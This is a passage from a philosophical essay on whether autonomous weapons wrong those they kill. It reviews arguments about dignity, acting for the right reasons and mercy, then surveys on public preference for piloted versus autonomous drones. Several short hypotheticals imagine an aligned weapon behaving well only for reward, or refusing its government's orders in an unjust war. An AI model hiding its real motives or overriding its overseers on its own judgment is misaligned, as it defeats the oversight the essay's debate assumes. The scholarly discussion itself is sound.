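Renic and Schwarz accept that every army needs systems and that the rules of war are a system too. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and eliminating them efficiently crowds out everything else. One of their examples is the Second Boer War, at the start of the twentieth century. British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the South African countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and uprooted the civilian population. People in the targeted category had no chance to show they were harmless. Renic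 and Schwarz argue that such systems degrade the people who run them as well as the people they kill, and that autonomous weapons build the same way of killing into the machine.

This is a strong reply to Arkin, who recommends robots because they do not get angry. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised, so the absence of anger is little comfort. The reply also affects the case of the two fighters, because if the pilot was working through a list of targets a system had produced, the likeness between the two deaths may be a reason to worry about the first rather than to accept the second.

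However, perfect alignment answers much of this. Kitchener's drives were cruel largely because of whom they swept up, and his officers chose the targets. A weapon aligned with today's law of war would refuse to attack women and children, though one aligned with its operators' intent would have made the drives more efficient. Renic and Schwarz also argue that improving these systems will often lead to deaths, and that the weapons are unlikely to work consistently in the confusion of war. Both objections are contingent on how the weapons are developed and how well they work.

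The remaining claim is that classifying people in order to kill them degrades them even if the classification is correct. But the law of war already lets soldiers kill people based on their category, without asking whether the individual is dangerous. Someone who finds that degrading has an objection to war in general, which the use of a machine only makes easier to see.

### The dignity of the living

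Saxon, in his Leiden University doctoral thesis, gives up the claim that the machine violates the dignity of the person it kills. International courts usually treat killing and degrading treatment as separate wrongs. In 2001, for example, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. Saxon concludes that dignity depends on how and why we are mistreated, not on who or what mistreats us.

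The legal evidence is less decisive than he suggests, because these rulings define particular crimes and do not settle what is morally degrading in a wider sense. He also mentions an International Criminal Court decision that counted burying corpses in latrine pits as an outrage upon dignity. An act can therefore legally be an indignity even if the victim never feels it, and the second fighter's ignorance of what killed him does not show that nobody wronged him.

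Saxon argues that autonomous weapons harm the dignity of the people who hand the decision over to them. People develop judgment by making hard choices and thinking about them afterwards. As autonomous weapons make war faster, soldiers and officials will have fewer chances to do either, and he expects their judgment to decline. They might still read in a log why the machine fired, but nobody would have thought the reasons through. Heyns worries about the citizens in whose name the weapons kill. People who have lived through war tell their children and grandchildren about the harm it did, and he fears that a society whose machines do the killing will have less reason to avoid the next war. Rosert and Sauer say that whether a human or a machine does the killing matters more for the society that kills than for the person who dies.

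Haiden objects that whoever launches the weapon still makes a moral choice, just as generals far from the battlefield do now. That is true of any single launch, but Saxon is concerned with the effects over many years. Some soldiers might also be glad to lose this responsibility, since killing can leave them with memories they never escape. Saxon accepts that the weapons could spare soldiers these memories, and that keeping people in charge may sometimes lead to more deaths. He thinks the loss of judgment is worse, though he allows for exceptional cases.

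Of all the versions of the objection, this one best distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons while still applying to perfectly aligned ones. A weapon that always judged correctly would give people even less reason to exercise their own judgment. With other weapons, the pilot and the officer who chooses the barracks as a target both have to judge whether to attack. Someone who lays a landmine makes no judgment about the person who steps on it, but no army could rely on landmines for most of its decisions about whom to attack.

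This objection differs from the one campaigners usually make, though. It depends on how much of the fighting people leave to machines, and a few Harpy missiles would hardly damage anybody's judgment. It is also partly a prediction about people, which could be false even if the machines work perfectly. It extends beyond weapons, since Heyns would require meaningful human control over artificial intelligence in general. Above all, it doesn't show that the machine wrongs the tank crew. Anyone who thinks it does has to rely on Koch's intuition about consciousness or on something like the contract between soldiers.

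## Whether a machine can kill for the right reasons

A gunner who fires at an enemy tank has a reason, whether he wants to protect the village behind him, fears his sergeant or enjoys killing. A machine that fires the same shell may have no reasons, at least in the sense that people do. Several philosophers think this difference matters even if the machine never picks a wrong target. Koch asked only that whoever kills a person be aware of doing so. These philosophers ask for more, but they disagree about whether the machine lacks moral judgment, respect for the enemy or the ability to have duties.

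### Judgment without rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two such arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, sets out one of them in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

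1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if somebody can codify that judgment, which means writing it out as a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his co-authors rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for their claim that nobody can codify moral judgment. McDowell thought that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Arkin's ethical governor illustrates the problem, since it spared the Taliban at the funeral only because of a rule about cemeteries.

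The claim that machines need a code has become less plausible. The 2015 paper describes an AI's behaviour as "entirely determined by the list of rules that it is programmed to follow". Danaher pointed out at the time that a machine could instead work out its own principles from a large number of examples, or perhaps copy the workings of a human brain. Large language models learn from examples, and armies already use them. American forces relied on Claude for operations in Iran in 2026, according to press reports cited in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A model that learns this way may still judge badly, but our inability to write down the rules of good judgment doesn't show that it must, since most children learn good judgment without such rules.

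Purves and his co-authors could fall back on the view that judgment requires consciousness or practical wisdom, which they think no computer will have. They say their claims, if true, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher agrees that this would make the objection one of principle, but thinks the claims are too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up a weapon.

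If the claims are true, they suggest that nobody could build a morally aligned weapon, because any real machine would sometimes judge wrongly. But we have assumed that the weapon makes no mistakes. The other argument in the 2015 paper does not depend on the weapon making mistakes.

### The racist soldier

Purves and his co-authors describe a man who hates an ethnic group and would love to kill its members, but knows he would go to prison for it. Then a neighbouring country, where most people belong to that group, invades his own. He enlists, shoots only lawful targets and obeys the rule of proportionality, but he kills each enemy soldier out of hatred. The co-authors think there is something morally wrong with his killing, even though an observer could not tell it from a good soldier's.

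They also imagine a sociopath who follows all the rules of war without feeling that they matter, and who resembles the machine more closely because neither hates anybody. They think we would object to sending him into combat, and that we should object to the machine for the same reason. They argue that acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, which a machine doesn't have, so it cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. They connect this with the just war tradition, in which Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's inner disposition as well as his conduct.

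The authors call this one moral reason against using the weapons, which other reasons could outweigh. They also accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. They would weigh this objection against the children the mine spared. But it is hard to believe that making a mine spare children introduces even a small wrong.

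Zając argues that we would hardly tell the sociopath to stop defending his country. If we would advise him only to feel differently about what he is doing, then we object to his character rather than his actions. Zając also suspects that the example works on us because we doubt that the sociopath will keep following the rules. A perfectly aligned weapon would remove that doubt. Soldiers have also always enlisted for adventure, for a wage or because their fathers did, so an army that accepted only people with pure motives would be very small.

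Motives sometimes determine what an act is. Giving somebody flowers to mock them isn't kind. The 2015 paper suggests that many acts in war may be like this, but Zając disagrees. A sniper who shoots a war criminal to stop him hurting a civilian has saved the civilian, whether he fired out of pity or cruelty. Zając allows that motives matter more when we judge a whole war, because a government's real aims show in how it fights over months, while a single shot is over too quickly for the shooter's motives to show.

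He seems right that the shot was permissible. We can think much worse of the racist soldier than of his comrades without thinking that he should have held his fire. Two of the argument's three authors, Purves and Jenkins, later noted in a 2020 paper with Michael Skerker that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

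### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* looks for the missing element in the relation between killer and victim rather than inside the killer. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. This explains a familiar limit on fighting. A soldier may shoot a machine-gunner who is firing at him, but he may not shoot the gunner's children to distract the gunner, even if that would work better, because the attack would not be a response to anything the children have done.

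Sparrow concludes that killing in war is permissible only within a relation between persons, in which the attacker recognises the target as a human being and acknowledges what makes it legitimate to attack him. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have that relation to him.

Sparrow himself raises the reply that the robot may be only a tool, and that the relation may hold between the target and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know whom the robot will kill, but missile officers and artillery crews rarely know either. Zając thinks a personal relationship is missing from almost all modern combat, and he does not see why the victims of an invasion should need one with the invaders before they may shoot back.

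Skerker and colleagues' more basic criticism is that Sparrow may have misread Nagel. Nagel's requirement concerns why somebody becomes a target. It is respectful to attack a soldier because he chose to fight, and disrespectful to attack him because of his ethnicity or because he happens to be in the area. A good enough machine could tell these cases apart, and would arguably meet Nagel's requirement better than a racist soldier who shoots legitimate targets because of their ethnicity.

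Another of Sparrow's arguments applies even if the robot is only a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. In surveys, many people are hostile to letting robots kill, and Sparrow takes this as evidence that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty that would class autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than many critics would like.

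In a reply to *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves called the supposed contrast with accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow answered in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that it is a mistake to consider only the civilians whom the robots might spare, because a weapon can be evil if it fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people it targets. Skerker and colleagues objected that poison gas and napalm, which people often consider evil weapons, cause gratuitous suffering, while a robot that fires an ordinary missile does not.

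A change in public opinion might answer the argument from convention, but no improvement in the weapon would. If people got used to robot soldiers, the strike on the second fighter on the mountain track would stop being disrespectful, even though the strike itself was the same. Some customs do work like that, such as covering one's head, which is respectful in one place of worship and rude in another. But on Sparrow's account, revulsion is part of what makes killing by machine wrong, while people who object to such killing usually think their revulsion responds to a wrong that is already there.

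### What soldiers owe one another

Skerker and colleagues argue from rights rather than attitudes. In their contract between soldiers, each gives up the right not to be attacked by enemies, provided those enemies understand the value of a human life. They explain why anyone would give up this right by comparing soldiers with the police. We owe it to one another to support just institutions, so we let the police search and arrest us in ways that would otherwise violate our rights. A tourist owes much the same to foreign police. Similarly, soldiers accept that enemy soldiers who follow the rules may attack them, because those soldiers are also serving their own people.

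Skerker and colleagues argue that we can give permissions only to beings that can also have duties. An executive can't send his seven-year-old daughter to negotiate in his place, for example, and an accountant who may read a client's papers may not pass them to another firm. To have duties, a being must see moral rules as more than the rules of a game. They argue that this requires knowing what its own life is worth to it, which involves having projects that matter to it and knowing that it will die. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he knows that their lives matter to them as his does to him. They say a weapon could reach the same figure for acceptable civilian deaths as he does and still not be performing the same action.

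On this view, the soldier must have moral understanding but need not use it. That protects the argument from Zając's point about impure motives, but it gives a curious result for the two bad soldiers of 2015. The racist presumably has the capacity and refuses to use it, so the enemies he kills have no complaint under the contract. Skerker and colleagues say that sociopaths who enjoy killing lack the capacity, so the enemies they kill do have a complaint. Two people killed in identical lawful attacks could therefore differ in whether they have a complaint, depending only on their killers' capacity for moral understanding.

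The contract gives soldiers on both sides equal permission to kill. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie defend only the weaker claim that opposing soldiers sometimes have equal status. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that a soldier loses his right not to be attacked by taking part in an unjust threat to others. If McMahan is correct, the crew of an invading tank made themselves liable to defensive force without giving anyone in particular permission to attack them. It is not obvious why a gunner may use that force but a machine may not.

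### The naked soldier

Under any of these theories, a soldier who has the right to shoot may choose not to. Michael Walzer collected several examples in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which philosophers now call cases of the "naked soldier". In the First World War, the writer Robert Graves was sniping from a hidden position when he saw a German taking a bath behind the enemy's front line. A bathing soldier is still a lawful target, but Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German. Another of Walzer's examples is the enemy with the falling trousers, whom Orwell did not shoot. Walzer thinks that such a man briefly stops looking like a soldier and looks like anyone else.

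People who value the possibility of mercy would say that the bather loses something if a machine replaces the sniper. That loss must be more than a chance of survival. If one sniper in twenty would let a bathing enemy live, an engineer could program a law-aligned weapon to spare one bather in twenty at random. The bather's chances would be the same, but nobody would call this mercy. A morally aligned weapon would improve his chances, because it would spare every bather whom a good person would spare. If something is still missing, it is the reason for sparing him, so the argument from mercy becomes the argument about reasons again.

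It is also doubtful that the bather is wronged if nobody considers mercy. He had no right to demand mercy from Graves or the sergeant, because mercy means giving people more than they have a right to.

Zając thinks it is easy to overlook the harm that mercy can do to one's own side, as when Grant spared the Confederates at Richmond and his own troops suffered for it. A private who spares an enemy has no authority to put his comrades at such risk. Zając suspects that such acts by soldiers on the just side of a war do more harm than good on average. He makes an exception for wars like the First World War, in which many of the soldiers were conscripts and, he thinks, both sides were in the wrong. In such a war, sparing an enemy soldier who is taking a bath could help to start a local truce.

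Zając finds it harder to dismiss the cases of children and of people whom an army forces to fight by threatening their families. He cites Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, whose small unit in Afghanistan saw the Taliban using a child of about six as a lookout. The soldiers risked an attack by a much larger force because they would not even consider killing the child. Zając answers that armies could give their weapons stricter orders in places where they might meet such fighters, and that soldiers working alongside the weapons could take back control.

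He is probably right that the loss of mercy does not justify a ban, but he could say more in favor of mercy. The drawback he describes is mostly the danger to comrades, which is lower when the comrades are machines. He notices this about child soldiers, whom a robot could go to great lengths to capture alive, but it also applies to the man in the bath. An army of robots could show more restraint than an army of frightened people, and would have less excuse for failing to.

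### A rifle, a pigeon or a person

All these objections treat the weapon as something that chooses whom to kill without understanding what it does. Critics reply with a dilemma that Skerker and colleagues discuss. If the weapon lacks moral understanding, it is a complicated rifle, and the person who kills is the commander, who has reasons. If it has moral understanding, it is a moral agent, and soldiers can give it the same permission they give each other. The critics conclude that using a machine does not wrong the target in either case.

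In a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, the philosopher Susanne Burri says that a weapon without understanding need not reason about morality, as long as a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. The reasons for the killing are then the officer's, as they are when the officer fires a rifle.

Armies already divide the reasons for an attack among different people this way. An observer on a hill sees enemy guns and radios their position. A commander decides that destroying them is worth the shells. The artillery crew can't see the target, but they load and fire because they trust the other two. The crew's own motive may be to finish work sooner, but nobody thinks this makes the attack impermissible.

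Skerker and colleagues accept this reply for simple weapons but not for sophisticated ones. They deny that a weapon must understand morality to follow the rules of war as well as people do, because poor moral judgment is only one of three reasons soldiers break those rules. Soldiers also misread the facts, and they react too slowly or miss. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 100 people in a year, 70 because they misread the facts, 20 because they reacted too slowly or missed, and 10 because of poor moral judgment. Machines might wrongly kill 50, with 20 deaths from misread facts, 5 from slow reactions or misses, and 25 from poor moral judgment. Such machines would have a better record than soldiers despite much worse moral judgment and without being moral agents, so the critics cannot infer understanding from good results.

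This works for a weapon that merely does better than soldiers, but a morally aligned weapon makes no moral mistakes either. Skerker and colleagues must rely on their claim that a machine might behave exactly as a moral agent would and still not feel the weight of anything to explain how it could do that without understanding. This may be possible, but the objection then rests entirely on consciousness, as it did for Koch.

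They are right that a weapon might be neither a rifle nor a person. They say that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked, because nobody can give a dog permission to kill. But a dog's attack is also terrifying and painful, so it is a poor test of whether the dog's lack of understanding matters. A better test is the pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained during the Second World War to steer a bomb by pecking at an image of the target, although the American military never used them. If an admiral released such bombs over an enemy harbour and let each pigeon steer towards whichever warship it noticed, the pigeon would choose the ship without understanding anything about killing. The sailors would die because the admiral wanted to destroy their fleet, and it is hard to see what further complaint they would have because a pigeon chose their ship.

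The admiral's reason justifies attacking every warship in the harbour, so it doesn't matter which one the pigeon picks. The same is true of intent-aligned weapons with narrow orders, and of a weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert. But the commander of the morally aligned weapon that killed the young man at the well had only a reason to trust the weapon, not the reasons that justified killing this man. If the weapon understands nothing, nobody had those reasons at the time. The artillery crew also act on trust, but somebody on the hill has seen the guns they are firing at and so has the reason for firing.

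So the rifle comparison holds only when the commander's own reasons cover the killing. When they don't, the weapon can still do the right thing to the young man, and if Zając is right about acts and motives, it does not wrong him. But no person has judged that he should die. An army that cares about this could keep its orders narrow enough for the commander's reasons to cover each death, though it would lose much of the benefit of a weapon with better judgment than the commander.

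### Giving orders to a moral agent

The weapon might instead understand the moral reasons for and against killing. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good has to make its own moral judgments. If so, the closer engineers come to building a morally aligned weapon, the less it will be like a rifle, which makes no such judgments.

If the weapon is a moral agent, most of the objections in this debate no longer apply. It can acknowledge the enemy as a person, as Sparrow wants, and it can have the same permission to kill that a soldier has. It can also show mercy to an enemy soldier it finds bathing. Someone who still objected would have to explain why it matters that the agent is a machine.

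Perfect moral alignment, as defined here, guarantees a weapon's behaviour but not its motives, so the weapon might still act for the wrong reasons. Engineers often train AI systems by rewarding them for good behaviour, and a weapon that understood morality might spare prisoners only for the reward. It would then be in much the same position as the racist soldier.

The greater difficulty is what we would owe such a weapon. Skerker and colleagues think that a being with duties must be able to fear death and to suffer over a decision to kill. To meet their standard, an army would have to build a machine that could suffer over killing and then order it to kill. Human soldiers face this too, but many of them volunteered, which a newly built machine has not done. Its makers could design it to want to fight, but if parents raised a child to want nothing except to be a soldier, the child's decision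 to enlist would not much reassure us.

A morally aligned agent would also refuse to fight in an unjust war, even if each order was lawful. At most one side in a war is just, so at least one government would have weapons that refused to fight for it. That government could alter the weapons' values, but doing this to a moral agent looks more like brainwashing than software maintenance. Purves and his co-authors worry that if a machine could be a better moral agent than we are, we might have to let it make all our moral decisions, including whether to go to war.

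Critics can therefore escape the objection by accepting that the weapon is a moral agent, but then a commander may no longer simply use it. Treating it as a tool is more practical, and it works as long as a person's reasons apply to each killing. But a commander might not know whether his weapon is an agent or a tool. Zając would accept behaviour that nobody can distinguish from understanding as good enough, while Skerker and colleagues would not. A weapon that only mimicked understanding would pass any behavioural test that a real agent passed. The army could therefore enslave an agent by treating it as a tool, or treat a tool as an agent and let the commander blame it for deaths that are his own responsibility.

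## Whether sparing civilians would outweigh the objection

Suppose an air force has to kill 100 enemy fighters. If human pilots choose the targets, they kill the fighters but also wrongly kill 12 civilians they mistake for fighters. A perfect weapon that chooses its own targets kills the same fighters without wrongly killing anyone. People who think a machine should not choose whom to kill have to say whether preventing that choice justifies the 12 civilian deaths.

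The number is plausible. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) cites data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian, though some of those strikes may have been lawful.

The example counts only wrongful deaths, but even a perfect weapon may kill bystanders when it judges their deaths proportionate. It also assumes that the air force would launch no more strikes with machines than with pilots, which might not be true in a real war. Suppose that 5 bystanders die lawfully in every 100 strikes, whoever chooses the targets. The pilots then kill 17 civilians in all. If the machine's spotless record encouraged the air force to launch 400 strikes instead of 100, the machine would kill 20 without making a mistake. But a government could limit the number of strikes, so this is a reason to restrain the people who order them, not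 to prefer pilots.

### Absolute prohibitions, weights and thresholds

If the objection of principle is absolute, the number of civilians makes no difference. Heyns comes close to this view. International law treats torture this way, forbidding it in all circumstances, even when it might save people. But when an official refuses to torture a prisoner, someone else kills the people whom the prisoner's information might have saved, whereas an air force that refuses to use the machine and sends pilots kills the 12 civilians itself.

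A defender of the absolute view could answer that the pilots kill the civilians by accident, whereas handing the decision to a machine is deliberate. Many moral traditions treat harm we only foresee as less serious than harm we intend. That distinction is less of an excuse when the accidents are predictable and the air force can prevent them. The 1977 treaty that contains the rule of proportionality also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm when they choose their weapons. If autonomous weapons were lawful, an air force might sometimes have to use them to comply with this requirement.

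The absolutist could also reject both methods and call off the strikes. This is consistent, but if the fighters are shelling a town, the townspeople suffer as a result. Most humanitarian critics are not pacifists and would not want to forbid every strike in which a pilot might make a mistake.

In many cases, nobody would have to choose between the civilians and the principle. The pilot could choose each target, and the machine could have a veto, as Arkin's governor has over the software that proposes attacks. A perfect machine would block every mistaken attack, so the 12 civilians would live, and no machine would have decided to kill anyone. But the air force would not attack the enemy fighters whom only the machine would have noticed, and pilots who knew that the machine would catch their mistakes might stop looking carefully. That choice remains only where no pilot can take part, perhaps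 because the enemy is jamming the radio link or because an attack is over before a person could react.

Other objectors think the wrong of machine killing should be weighed against other considerations. Purves and his co-authors say this of their own argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Let *w* be how bad it is for a machine rather than a person to choose to kill a fighter, as a fraction of how bad it is to kill a civilian wrongly. Using the machine for all 100 strikes adds 100*w* of this wrong and prevents 12 wrongful deaths. On this view, the air force should prefer pilots only if *w* is greater than 0.12.

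An objector who would still send the pilots must think that being selected by a machine is about an eighth as bad as being an innocent person killed by a pilot's mistake. That is hard to believe of the second fighter on the mountain track, who would have died that night anyway and never knew what had selected him.

The calculation also gives odd results. If pilots improved and wrongly killed only 2 civilians in 100 strikes, *w* would need to be only a little over 0.02, so the objection might succeed just because pilots had become more careful. If each strike hit a barracks with 50 fighters inside, 5,000 fighters would count against the 12 civilians, and a *w* of 0.0025 would be enough to rule out the machine. Someone who thought machine killing only slightly wrong would then allow it against single fighters but forbid it against barracks, although campaigners worry most about machines that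 pick out individuals.

Some philosophers would refuse to add up the wrongs in this way. They think no number of mild headaches could justify letting one person die. On their view, if being chosen as a target by a machine is something like an insult, 5,000 such insults do not outweigh one civilian's life, and the objection succeeds only if the wrong to each fighter is grave. Saxon's objection does not fit the calculation at all, because the loss of human judgment he fears does not grow with each strike. A hundred strikes would hardly affect human judgment, though decades of war by machine might.

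A prohibition with a threshold falls between these views. It holds until breaking it would save enough people, as in Walzer's exception for a leader facing catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. A commander who orders 100 strikes would save only 12 civilians by using the machine, so he may not use it. But if the air force's commanders together order 10,000 strikes, the machine would save 1,200 civilians, so the air force may use it for the same strikes that each commander may not.

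The government is deciding whether to buy the weapons, so the larger total seems the right one to use. But then any long enough war will cross the threshold. A defender of the prohibition could say that the lives must be at stake in a single emergency, as in Walzer's case. That would keep the prohibition in place for ordinary strikes, but the defender would have to explain why 1,200 deaths matter less when they happen a few at a time.

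### What the civilians would choose

The 12 civilians seem to have a strong argument for the machine. Imagine that they live in a village of 1,000 people, none of whom knows who will die. Each villager has a 1.2 per cent chance of a wrongful death with pilots and no chance of one with the machine. If the air force asked the villagers beforehand, each would have a reason to choose the machine and none to choose the pilots.

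One reply is that agreeing to a lower risk doesn't make every way of lowering it permissible. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person at random and use the organs to save several patients. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of living to old age, so everyone would have a reason to sign up in advance, but most people still think it would be monstrous. The comparison is unfair, though, because the lottery kills someone who would otherwise have lived, while the machine kills only fighters whom the pilots would have killed too.

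Blinding lasers are a closer parallel. A 1995 treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, although armies may shoot the same soldiers dead. Many soldiers would probably rather be blinded than killed, and defenders of the lasers made this point at the time, but governments banned them anyway. So the law already forbids at least one weapon that some of its victims might have preferred to being killed.

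The villagers also cannot consent on behalf of the fighters. They would have the same reason to choose a poison gas that harmed only fighters, but that would not answer a fighter's complaint about the gas. Their choice of the machine shows that it does not wrong *them*, and that they would have a serious complaint against an air force that had the machine but sent pilots instead. Whether it wrongs the fighters depends on arguments like the contract between soldiers, which the villagers' preferences do not affect.

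We could include the fighters by asking someone who does not know whether he will be a villager or one of the 100 fighters. His chance of being a civilian whom the pilots wrongly kill is 12 in 1,100, and his chance of being a fighter who dies either way is 100 in 1,100. He will choose the pilots only if he minds dying by a machine's choice, rather than a person's, more than 12 per cent as much as he minds a wrongful death. This repeats the earlier calculation, so it gives no independent support to the machine.

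Surveys have not found that people prefer autonomous weapons. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71 per cent wanted their own country to fight with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon. It also describes a 2024 survey in Japan that found no significant preference either way. But people who prefer remotely operated weapons may do so only because they expect a human operator to be more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to tell respondents that the operator is no more accurate than the machine.

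### When people learn that the machine is more accurate

Rosendorf and colleagues did this in an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read that their country had joined a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous one. Both options kept the UN troops safe but carried a risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

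One group received no further information. The others read that, according to data from previous operations, the piloted drone was as likely as the autonomous one to make this mistake, somewhat more likely, or much more likely. The researchers compared the groups' odds of choosing the autonomous drone, meaning the number of people who chose it for each person who chose the piloted one.

| What participants read about mistakes | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
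|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to make them | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| Autonomous drone somewhat less likely | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| Autonomous drone much less likely | 1.2 times (could be chance) | about 66% |

The last three shares are approximations calculated from the reported odds. A modest advantage in accuracy raised the share from a small minority to a majority, but a large advantage raised it little further.

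Much of the initial hostility to the autonomous drone seems to have depended on beliefs about risk. When the researchers gave the same scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks, the average guess was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. People who believe the autonomous drone is riskier have a good reason to choose the pilot, even if they don't object to machine killing in principle. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the pilot, as did most of those who had read that the risks were equal. For many of them, the preference for a human being seems to act as a tie-breaker, which they will give up to spare some civilians.

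About a third of participants still chose the pilot when the machine was much less likely to make a mistake. A larger advantage hardly changed their choice, as we would expect if their objection was absolute. They may also have doubted the numbers. The researchers described the drone's past record, and a cautious person might not trust that record to hold in the next strike. Participants who wanted neither drone then had to pick one, so the main results don't show how many would have called off the strike.

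Responsibility mattered less than philosophers might expect. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing. They were not significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. This does not refute Sparrow, who was writing about what justice requires, not public opinion.

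In that survey, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although the Americans in these surveys were plainly hostile to the autonomous drone. This counts against Sparrow's other argument, that sending a robot expresses contempt because people see it that way.

The word "dignity" may be part of the reason. No participant used it when the researchers asked them to explain their choices, yet one wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", which is close to what Heyns or Koch would say. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. The researchers later measured concern for dignity in 836 of the original participants, partly by asking whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.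 But in the groups who had read that the machine made fewer mistakes, this concern no longer reliably predicted their choice.

### Outcomes and comparisons

An earlier set of experiments seems to point the other way. One experiment in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) described an American drone that spots a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Either a colonel or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. In one version, the missile misses the suspect and kills four children on their way to school. In another, it kills him and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make the decision.

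People rated both the colonel and CompNet more highly when the strike succeeded, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly. Across the two versions, the colonel averaged 3.5 and CompNet 1.9. The more participants thought the decider could think and feel, the more acceptable they found its decision, which is close to Koch's intuition that a killer should have a mind. The scenario described CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but participants still strongly preferred the colonel in a version of the failed strike without that remark.

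Someone could give CompNet a low rating even after it hits the right man because they think computers make more mistakes. That objection would still be contingent on the computer's reliability, so the low rating may not show an objection that would remain if the computer were reliable. One successful strike is little evidence that the computer is more reliable than the colonel, especially when the colonel's strike goes equally well, just as a driver who gets home safely after drinking has not shown that he should have driven.

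Bigman and Gray did compare reliability in a medical case, where the decision was whether to risk operating on an injured child. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants wanted the computer to decide. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent did. The drone experiment showed much the same pattern.

The effect vanished when some participants rated only a doctor and others only a computer. All of them read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, but a computer with a 95 per cent record got no significantly better rating than one with a 75 per cent record. So people give accuracy a lot of weight when they choose between the two, but much less when they judge the machine by itself. Choosing between a human and a machine is closer to the air force's actual decision. But it also makes people compare numbers, and a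 person can choose the machine as the lesser evil while still thinking there is something wrong with it.

Many people prefer a human and a machine together to either alone. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 participants a doctor, a computer or a doctor with the computer's advice, 64 picked the doctor with advice, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. In a March 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026), 81 per cent of Americans wanted both a human and an AI to read their medical scans, even assuming the AI was more accurate. The drone experiment offered no such combination. If it had offered a pilot whose mistakes a machine could veto, far fewer people might have chosen to leave the pilot out.

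### Beyond the United States

To test whether Americans are unusual, and whether people are more permissive when the target is a terrorist group, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal* (2026). The enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about mistakes, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, where some of the researchers work. Support was higher overall in China than in the other three.

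In a larger survey, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". This last use was the least popular in every country. The researchers measured opposition in principle with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with the statements were more likely to reject the fully autonomous system, but their agreement predicted little about their support for military AI in general.

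So the public distinguishes between AI that helps soldiers and AI that kills without them. But Jungherr and colleagues did not tell people how accurate the system was, and they point out that their questions don't measure opposition that depends on results. Agreeing in a questionnaire that machines should *never* do something does not commit anyone to an absolute prohibition. The Americans who thought that only humans should kill humans would presumably have agreed too, yet many of them seem to have accepted the more accurate drone.

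### People who would never switch

A moral objection to autonomous weapons can still depend on their results. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, ask whether people hold their view of the weapons as a moral conviction, and whether that view concerns what the weapons are or what they will bring about. In an earlier version of the paper, they named four types of reaction. A person with a "moral instinct" rejects the weapons for what they are. A person with a "moral outcome" view may feel just as strongly, but cares about results, such as how many civilians die. The other two types, concern with military results and scepticism about the technology, do not rest on moral conviction.

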